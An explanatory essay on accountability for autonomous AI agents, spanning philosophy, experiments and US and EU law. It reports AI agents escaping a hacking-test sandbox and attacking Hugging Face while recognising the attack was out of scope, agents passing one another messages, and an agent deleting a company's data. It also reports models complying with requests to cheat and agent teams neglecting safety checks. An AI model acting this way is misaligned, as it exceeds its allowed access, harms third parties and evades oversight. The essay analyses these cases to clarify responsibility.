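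In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible can take several forms, including demanding an explanation and correcting behaviour, and that people can adapt these practices to machines. But if correcting an agent counts as holding it responsible, a company could retrain its agent and declare the matter closed without anyone explaining who gave the agent its permissions. DeBardeleben counts such changes as engineering feedback, not accountability.

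Trystan Goetze proposed in 2022 that computing professionals should take *vicarious responsibility* for the systems they build, much as parents apologise and make amends for damage done by their children, even when the parents did nothing wrong. This suits the case of the seller who lost £90 despite every reasonable precaution, because the seller gets an apology and the money without anyone being falsely blamed. The same reasoning could extend to the deployer, which put the agent to work and benefits from it. Vicarious responsibility would be a bad substitute for blame in the original lamp case, where an apology for what "our agent" did could distract from the manager who knew about the missing limit.

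John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a 2022 paper, Danaher considers tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody, such as deciding which patient gets the last ventilator. Leaving such a choice to a machine may spare people a terrible burden. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a gap is not necessarily a problem, and that autonomous systems need not create one. Danaher's argument covers few operational decisions. Deleting the wrong database is not a tragic choice, since a better option was available. Even in the hospital, somebody would have decided to use the machine and chosen what it should take into account, and the patients' families could reasonably ask about both decisions.

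### Meaningful human control

Many people who accept that responsibility gaps are possible want to prevent them through "meaningful human control", a phrase that came out of debates over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition in 2018, with two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for what it does.

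Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A refund agent that follows the marketplace's policy within limits set by a well-informed manager could meet both. If a tired employee has to approve every action, the agent might meet neither, because the employee may not understand what they are approving. The lamp case failed the tracking condition because the agent did not respond to the marketplace's good reasons for not refunding satisfied buyers.

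The tracing condition helps examine the decision to restart OpenAI's tests. Some staff knew that the agents had been leaving one another messages, but the leaders handling the takeover of the package store did not yet know this or see why it mattered. If whoever approved the restart didn't know either, then people at the company had the necessary knowledge, but no one had both that knowledge and the power to decide.

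Another weakness of the definition is that a company could satisfy the tracing condition on paper by training one employee and telling them they are responsible, without giving them the power to change the agent's permissions. That employee could easily become a moral crumple zone. The person to whom responsibility is traced should therefore also control what the agent is permitted to do.

### The accountability horizon

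Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical version of the gap. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among the people and AI agents involved in an outcome:

- *Attributability*: only participants whose actions affected the outcome can receive a share.
- *Foreseeability*: a participant's share cannot exceed the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
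- *Non-vacuity*: at least one participant must have more than a trivial share.
- *Completeness*: the shares must add up to exactly one.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and agents influence each other, such as a doctor who reviews an AI system's advice and feeds corrections back to it. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If Λ is the lowest result among the agents in the loop, they argue, nobody in the loop can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. With *n* participants, the shares can then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). This is less than one whenever

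*Λ > 1 − 1/n*

This threshold is called the accountability horizon. In a loop of three participants, it is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each participant can have a share of at most 0.3, so the total is at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Better records or audits cannot close this gap unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy.

The last step is simple arithmetic, so the result depends on the conditions. Completeness is the easiest condition to doubt. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility can add up to three, and no responsibility seems to be missing when they do. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness partly by citing the legal rule that can make each of several defendants liable for an entire loss, but that rule fits badly with shares that must total one.

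The foreseeability condition also limits blame more than ordinary judgment does. If a manager knows that an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a database and does nothing, though removing the risk would take five minutes, most people would blame the manager heavily. Under this condition, the manager's share of responsibility could be no more than 1%.

The most serious problem is who counts as a participant. The proof concerns outcomes that nobody outside the loop causally affected. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every such loop produces these outcomes, because an outsider's action does not change how the participants behave. But a deployer does change how they behave when it sets permissions. The marketplace's manager was not in the loop between the employee and the agent, yet could have prevented the loss by setting one limit. The lamp case therefore falls outside the theorem, as does almost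 any harm that a different permission would have prevented.

Shares of responsibility can also go to AI agents. In a worked example from a hospital, one physician and two AI systems form a loop with a Λ of 0.175, far below the threshold, so Tibebu and Shemtaga count it as governable. The physician's share can be at most 0.825, and the rest would have to go to software, which cannot be held accountable. If the aim is for people to be accountable, the threshold is too high.

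None of the paper's three main examples crosses the threshold. The hospital is well below it, and a system for advising elected officials contains no loop. A group of trading agents comes close at 0.621, but crosses it only after Tibebu and Shemtaga raise the agents' autonomy. They also ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which they describe as a check of its internal consistency, not as evidence about real deployments.

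The paper identifies a real difficulty. When an agent and its reviewers adapt to each other, each may be unable to predict the joint result, so asking what any one of them foresaw will do little to establish who is responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest preventing agents from adapting to reviewers' responses during a decision. They also accept that assigning responsibility is no longer impossible if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. An organisation can take responsibility as a group, but someone outside the loop must still be able to change it.

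### How people assign blame in experiments

Experiments have measured whom people actually blame, which is separate from the philosophical question of who deserves blame. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) ran a laboratory game in which one player could divide money fairly, divide it unfairly or pass the choice to a second player. The unfair division benefited both players at the expense of two others, who had a chance to punish them. When the second player chose the unfair division, most of the punishment shifted to that player, even though the first had delegated the decision and profited from it. Avoiding punishment was also a strong motive for delegating.

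The results of that game show that delegating a decision can protect the person who delegates it from blame, which is a reason to examine the delegation separately from the act. They do not show that a company can shift blame to software in the same way, because the second player was a person who chose freely and could lose money, while an AI agent has nothing to lose.

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame in imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore pay too little attention to defects in automated cars. In Tempe, both the operator and the software failed. The experiment suggests that an obvious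 human mistake can draw attention away from a design that was also at fault, though it does not show that prosecutors charged only Vasquez for this reason.

Delegation may also change what people are willing to ask for. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) had participants report die rolls, with higher numbers earning more money. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could delegate the reporting to a machine by choosing a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five were honest. Participants cheated less if they had to give the machine explicit rules. In further experiments with written instructions, AI models were far more likely than human agents to comply with requests to cheat as much as possible.

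This gives a less innocent explanation for vague instructions. A manager who tells an agent to "bring refund costs down" might benefit if it rejects valid claims, even though the manager never asked for that. Chockler and Halpern distinguish between what a person knew and what they should have known. Without that distinction, the manager could avoid blame by taking care not to find out. The stakes in Köbis's experiments were small and the cheating hurt no identifiable victim, so managers who deal with real customers may behave better.

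### Diffusion within teams of agents

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to help in an emergency if they thought others had also noticed it. They called this *diffusion of responsibility*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something similar happens among AI agents. The agents are not morally responsible for anything, so here the term describes a behaviour, in which an agent working in a team fails to prevent a harm it would have prevented alone.

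Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent working alone with a manager agent that divided the work among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them at $4,000 each would bring the average to $1,445 per patient, even if everyone else was discharged at $500, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

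The teams usually missed more cases. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 it was about 35 points lower, and with two other models the difference was five points or less. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

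Srinivasan and colleagues had another model search the agents' transcripts for reasons why the single agent did better. In the sepsis task, team members were less likely than the single agent to test the finished software, to notice that it would miss patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. They often treated the problem as outside their assigned part. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. The model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support them with quotations. The behaviours also explained less in the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

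Several obvious remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task. Having the agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager agent wrote a document of safety requirements and put one programmer agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any file. This brought the teams close to the single agent's results in both tasks, except with Opus 4.6 on the news task, where an eight-point gap remained.

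All five models came from Anthropic, and the researchers chose tasks in which earlier work had already found a gap, so other teams of agents may behave differently. The failures still resemble those of human organisations, in that each agent did its own part and nobody had the job of checking the whole. Deployers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks. PocketOS, for example, lost its data because an agent went beyond its task. Whoever sets up the team has to decide which agent may do so and for what purpose.

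An AI agent acting as safety lead needs more power than its teammates. Permission to change any file lets it repair a dangerous fault but also increases the damage its mistakes can do. The agent cannot be held accountable for those mistakes, so a person has to decide how much access it gets and what it may do without approval.

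## Whose act it is in law

A court has to decide for one side or the other, even where a philosopher might conclude that nobody is responsible for the harm. Software can't be either side because it is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, owe a debt or stand trial. Lawyers therefore need rules of *attribution*, which determine when an agent's action counts as the act of a person or a company. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) finds that the people and entities behind an agent are generally accountable for what it does. The rules are clearest for contracts and least clear for crimes, where a prosecutor usually has to prove what somebody knew or intended.

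### Contracts that nobody read

Suppose a café chain's AI purchasing agent buys 100 lamps overnight from the lamp seller's AI sales agent, at £25 each, and no person at either business sees the deal until morning. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that 49 US states have adopted, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did or of the terms they reached. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person's review. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds these contracts, provided the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

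That proviso leaves open when an action is attributable. The official commentary on the 1999 Act treats the program as a tool and holds whoever employs it responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own. But the drafters wrote that programs might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and left it to the courts to adapt.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which a United Nations commission wrote for countries to enact, is more direct. It lets the parties agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to take such actions. Under either approach, the café chain could not refuse the lamps on the ground that its agent had misread the stock figures.

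Mistakes are harder to resolve. The US Act lets an individual cancel after a slip, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the other side's program offered no chance to correct it and the individual acts promptly. It gives no similar right to the business that deployed the program. If the seller's agent had offered the lamps at 25p, the seller would have to rely on the ordinary contract law of mistake. The Model Law offers countries a specific rule for such cases, under which the café chain could not rely on the price if the seller could not reasonably have expected the agent to offer it and the chain knew or should have known this. A buyer should suspect a mistake if a £25 lamp is offered at 25p, but not if it is offered at £20.

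### A chatbot's promise

Moffatt v Air Canada (2024) concerned a chatbot's statement, not a contract made by software. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page that contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the discount when Moffatt applied for it.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no duty to check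 one part against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it dealt with a program that could only talk, but its reasoning extends easily to an agent that acts. A business that must honour a false promise of a refund can hardly disown a refund its agent has already paid. However, the tribunal only had to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, so it did not need to ask what anyone at the airline knew about the chatbot's answer.

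### What the programmer knew

Some legal rules do depend on knowledge. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs trade with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that worked unattended. In April 2017, a lapse in Quoine's software maintenance cut off its supply of outside prices, and most offers on the exchange disappeared. B2C2's program no longer had market prices, so it used a fallback price that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set at ten bitcoins for one ether. That was about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's software now calculated that some customers had too little collateral and automatically bought ether for them at B2C2's price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

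Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 had known it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what Boonen had known and expected between the writing of the program and the trades. They ruled for B2C2, finding that Boonen had not set the extreme price to exploit anyone's mistake, and that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract.

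Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed any such trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

The majority's method suited a program that always produces the same output from the same input, under rules that a person has written, but nobody writes the price that an AI agent will ask. Suppose a deployer tells an agent to get the best deal it can, and the agent takes advantage of a supplier's misplaced decimal point. The model's developer knew nothing about the deal, and the deployer did not have a supplier's mistake in mind. If a court looked only for actual knowledge, the deployer would keep the bargain, and companies would be safer the less they knew about their agents. Under Mance's test, the deployer's ignorance would not help if a reasonable trader would have seen the error.

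### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

The word "agent" suggests a comparison with brokers, estate agents and employees. In the common law, agency arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and both must be legal persons. The American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law of Agency (2006), which US courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

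Agency law would be useful when an agent exceeds its authority. Suppose a human employee with a £100 limit refunds £400. The marketplace is bound by the refund if its own conduct gave the buyer good reason to think the employee could issue it, a rule called *apparent authority*. The marketplace can discipline the employee and perhaps recover the money from them. A court could apply apparent authority to software without much difficulty, but the marketplace would have nobody to discipline or sue. The buyer may also struggle to identify anything the marketplace did, beyond letting the software answer, that suggested the software had authority.

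Treating AI agents as employees might also make it easier for deployers to avoid liability, even though "employee" sounds like a stricter label than "tool". An employer is generally not liable for what an employee does entirely outside the job. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, OpenAI could argue that agents which attacked Hugging Face had abandoned their assigned work. A company cannot make that argument about a tool that behaves unexpectedly.

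It is also unclear who the principal would be. *AI agent agency* describes layers of control by developers, hosts and providers that divide an agent's loyalties before a user gives it any instructions. A human estate agent owes the client loyalty and can refuse a job that conflicts with it, whereas an AI shopping agent may work under a developer's standing instructions that the user has never seen. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls the developer a third party to an otherwise two-party relationship.

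In "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose avoiding these problems by judging the people and companies that design and use AI programs by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk. Many legal rules depend on intention, which Ayres and Balkin think AI programs lack. If courts insisted on finding it, a company could reduce its liability by replacing employees with software. They argue that a company should owe no less care when it acts through an AI program than when it acts through a person.

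This objective standard would have led to Mance's answer in the case of the misplaced decimal point. It also directs courts to the design decisions that matter most when an agent acts alone, such as leaving refunds unlimited. But people can be at fault under it without ever realising they were doing anything wrong. That is familiar in compensation claims but much harder to accept when the penalty is prison.

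### Crimes that require intent

Criminal law can easily cover a person who deliberately tells an AI agent to break into a bank. Under the *innocent agent* principle, someone who gets a child or an unwitting courier to carry out a crime is as guilty as if they had done it personally, and the same principle can apply when they use software. The law is harder to apply when a user gives an AI agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it.

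Krook extends this case to an agent with a credit card, which can hire people through online labour platforms to deliver a parcel, take a photograph or attend a meeting. If those errands together make up a burglary, the people hired may not know it, the user may never have wanted it, and the agent cannot have a guilty mind. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable (liable without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge, and would create separate offences for knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. Legislators mostly reserve strict criminal liability for regulatory offences, partly because it can punish someone who was careful.

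The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. One of its offences covers recklessly causing damage, but the access itself must still be intentional. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No person at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

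At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the incident. Johnson quotes him as saying that the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm's substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the human intent that a prosecutor lacks. A US court can convict a company of a federal crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's intent then counts as the company's. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope. If employees had written the same thing, a prosecutor would have had evidence of both the act and the state of mind, but courts have no established rule for treating an agent's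 written reasoning as intent. Ohm told the senators that the requirement to prove intent could limit hacking laws because it was written for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." Bailey also doubted that amending the statute would necessarily help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

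Prosecutors could look for intent among OpenAI's staff instead, but different people there knew different parts of what the agents were doing. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of a bank's employees as the bank's own. Other courts have been reluctant to establish intent this way, since two people who each know half of something may not intend anything. Even taken together, OpenAI's staff knew before 8 July only that agents had broken their limits inside the company's own network, and did not know of an attack on Hugging Face.

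### Whether repetition creates knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity attorney, told Johnson that only the organisation where this first happened could say it did not know its agents might behave this way. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju said, "we can't say that anymore". OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents also probed other targets, including government websites.

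However, knowing that something can happen differs from knowing that it is happening. Suppose each test of a hacking agent has a 1% chance of ending in a break-in. A company that runs one test takes a risk, and lawyers would ask whether taking it was reckless. A company that runs 500 independent tests has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, of at least one break-in. That company can be practically certain that its programme will break into somebody's computer, though it can't say whose or when.

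Criminal lawyers disagree about whether this kind of statistical certainty amounts to knowledge. A builder who puts up many skyscrapers can predict that some worker will die, yet nobody charges the builder with knowingly killing that worker. But the builder has a useful purpose and takes precautions. A company that repeated the same test in the same sandbox after several escapes would have a weaker excuse, and Kajunju's argument would be strongest against it. Even then, the argument supports a finding of recklessness more easily than one of intentional access, which is why some senators want to change the statute.

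### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the CFAA to cover operators and developers. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes the terms. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

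Almost any developer of a leading model knows that it can hack, and many measure how well it does so. A case against a developer would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is an objective test of the kind Ayres and Balkin recommend. "Should have known" is the language of negligence, so a negligent developer could apparently become a criminal. Roll Call, reporting Hawley's outline before the announcement, described the standard for developers as reckless design, which would require much more than carelessness. The final wording matters because a small company that releases a capable model with ordinary safeguards might be liable under a negligence standard but not under a recklessness standard.

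OpenAI was both operator and developer in July. Running ExploitGym without the usual filters would not by itself settle a case under the bill, because a sandbox is also a safeguard. A jury would have to decide whether the sandbox was a reasonable safeguard on 7 July, two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over part of it.

Reports conflict on whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced it. A day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote only that they had announced plans to introduce it. It has not become law, and any bill Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers and are preparing their own legislation on company liability, according to EconoTimes'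 *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), so a version of the bill could return.

LaCasse reports that Ohm made a different proposal at the hearing, which was to let consumers use the CFAA to sue developers and deployers whose agents commit cyberattacks. The Act already lets some victims sue violators, but they have to prove the violation, including intent. A new right to sue would therefore add little unless Congress also relaxed that requirement.

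### California's bar on the autonomy defence

In California civil cases, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under the section, defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, point to the fault of other people or companies, and raise any other defence the law allows. If the lamp seller sued the marketplace in California for the £9,000, a court might treat the arguments as follows.

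| The marketplace's argument | Under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| "The agent decided to refund everyone by itself" | Barred |
| "The lamps were faulty, so the seller owed the refunds anyway" | Open, as evidence about causation |
| "No reasonable business would have foreseen this" | Open, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "The developer sold us an agent that obeys strangers" | Open, as evidence of another party's fault |
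| "The seller's contract accepts refund losses" | Open, as a separate defence |

The third argument is close to the first. A deployer could describe an agent's independence in detail to show that its conduct was unforeseeable, and a judge would have to decide when that evidence amounted to the forbidden defence. But a court can test unforeseeability against what the deployer did. The marketplace would have to explain why it expected no mass refunds when it had set no limit on their number, a question the court would not have reached if the marketplace could simply answer that the agent did it.

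The section does not create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable, so the seller would still have to prove every element of an existing claim. It prevents the developer, the company that modified the product and the company that used it from blaming the software, but it does not decide between them, so each can still blame the others.

### The suit against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face intrusion. The complaint relies on California's computer crime statute, which forbids accessing a computer, or causing someone else to access it, "knowingly and without permission". As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains, LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents, not the company, did the hacking.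 LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible for what the agents did because it developed and deployed them.

Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face was not taking action. The computer crime statute lets the owner of the affected computers or data sue. LASST owns neither, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff challenge a business practice that violates another statute, but only if the plaintiff has lost money or property. To meet that requirement, LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, but the court excluded time spent on the lawsuit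 itself. LASST is not seeking damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not allow.

Section 1714.46 does not solve LASST's hardest problem, which is meeting the "knowingly" requirement. Barring OpenAI from blaming the agents helps to show that OpenAI caused the access, but not that OpenAI knew about it. To meet the knowledge requirement, the complaint alleges both that the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face without permission and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

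The allegation about the agents depends on the court accepting that software can know something in the legal sense and that its knowledge belongs to the company. The allegation about the staff is more conventional but needs evidence that nobody has published. In federal law, wilful blindness means believing that a fact is very likely and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Whoever restarted the tests may have been careless about the chance of another escape, but that would not meet this standard. If the case continues, LASST could demand internal documents that show who knew what on 7 July, which may do more for accountability than the injunction.

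The complaint alleges that OpenAI's practices were unfair as well as unlawful, because the company disabled safeguards, set tasks that agents could not solve as intended and left others to bear the harm. The unfairness claim depends less on knowledge, since a court could judge those choices without deciding what an agent knew.

LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, "themselves or through artificial intelligence agents". The statute already prohibits much of this, but a company that disobeys an injunction can face penalties for contempt of court. Whitmer told Lotz that the group hopes to make OpenAI and its competitors change how they develop models. This wording might not achieve that, because after another escape OpenAI could argue that it had not knowingly accessed anything without authorisation. An injunction requiring a second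 barrier around hacking tests would be easier to enforce.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the intrusion a serious incident but the suit "completely without merit". This was the company's only reported response as of 3 October, four days after LASST filed, and the case had reportedly not gone beyond the complaint. Anthropic, which is not a party, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

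### Making the agent a legal person

Some writers would avoid these searches for a human mind by giving AI agents their own legal status. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. There is a precedent for non-human legal persons in companies. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* suggests that responsibility could extend to agents where tracing it to people becomes impractical. In its scenario, the law would treat an agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and only later as a responsible individual.

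The main objection to legal personhood for AI agents is that it would protect the companies behind them. A company acts through directors and employees whom a court can punish, and it usually has assets. An AI agent has no such people or assets unless somebody supplies them, so a developer could shield itself by assigning its riskiest work to an agent with legal personhood. Krook also finds it unsatisfying, on practical grounds, to hold agents responsible for crimes. The Commission did not adopt the Parliament's suggestion, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

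Supporters can reply that the law could require every such agent to have insurance or a fund. The lamp seller could then collect £9,000 from the agent, but only because a statute had made the marketplace or the developer provide the money. The statute could instead require one of them to pay the seller directly.

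## Who pays for the harm

Even if the refunds count as the marketplace's own act, the lamp seller can recover the £9,000 only by also showing that someone was careless, that a product was defective or that a contract promised compensation. These claims need different proof and cover different losses.

### What a missing confirmation step costs

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been on board was ashore. By Hand's test, a party owes a precaution if

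*B < P × L*

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the cost has to be less than the reduction in expected harm.

Suppose a company lets an agent delete databases without confirmation. The agent makes 200 deletions a year, one in 10,000 is a mistake, and each mistake costs £500,000. The expected harm is £10,000 a year. Suppose also that only deletions can do serious harm, that an engineer's time costs £60 an hour, and that checking a deletion takes three minutes and causes a little delay.

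| Precaution | Yearly cost | Expected harm prevented | Owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer confirms each deletion and catches half the mistakes | £1,000 | £5,000 | Yes |
| The engineer catches only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | £1,000 | £1,360 | Yes, narrowly |
| An engineer spends 30 seconds on each of the agent's 50,000 actions | £25,000 | £10,000 at most | No |
| A 48-hour delay lets staff cancel nine mistakes in ten | £2,000 | £9,000 | Yes |

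Whether the company has a duty to add a safeguard also depends on the safeguards it already has. With the delay in place, £1,000 of expected harm remains. A confirmation step that halved this would cost £1,000 and prevent £500 of expected harm, so the company would no longer have a duty to add one.

The breach in this calculation is the earlier decision to let deletions run unconfirmed, not a mistake anyone made on the day. An operator's mistake can also be a breach. If the company had a confirmation step and an engineer approved the harmful deletion without reading it, reading it would have taken £3 of the engineer's time, against an expected harm of £50 per deletion. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so the victim could recover from the company in either case.

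L includes everyone's losses. If only £50,000 of the £500,000 loss fell on the company and the rest on its customers, the confirmation step would save the company £500 a year and cost it £1,000. A manager who looked only at the company's own accounts would leave the step out. Negligence law gives that manager a reason to count the customers' £450,000 as well.

The formula is harder to apply in real cases than with invented figures. The company holds most of the evidence about how often its agent makes mistakes, and many judges instead ask juries what a reasonable person would have done. English and American courts also restrict negligence claims for *pure economic loss*, which is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. The lamp seller lost only money, so a negligence claim could fail even if the missing cap was plainly careless.

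### Liability without fault in Europe

Product liability does not depend on carelessness. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that left the status of software unclear. It applies to products first supplied or used commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.)

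The directive treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. If a defective model makes an agent defective, the victim can claim full compensation from the manufacturer of either the agent or the model. A marketplace that only buys and configures an agent would probably not be a manufacturer. It might become one by substantially modifying the agent, for example by giving it a more dangerous purpose that its manufacturer had not foreseen.

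The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and requires courts to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. This comes close to answering Matthias's responsibility gap directly. If a lift that learned from its traffic injured a passenger, the manufacturer could not escape liability just because the lift had changed its own settings.

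According to the same recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration while using a machine. An agent's developer may therefore struggle to blame a user who approved a harmful command after many harmless ones, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that is still within their control. A developer that can update an agent remotely has that control, so it could be liable for an update that made the agent more destructive. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but courts will judge this by the most advanced knowledge available rather than the developer's own. Member states may remove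 this second defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The rules on proof help claimants because companies hold the evidence. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Someone injured by an AI system therefore does not have to explain how it works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

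### The losses the directive leaves out

Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

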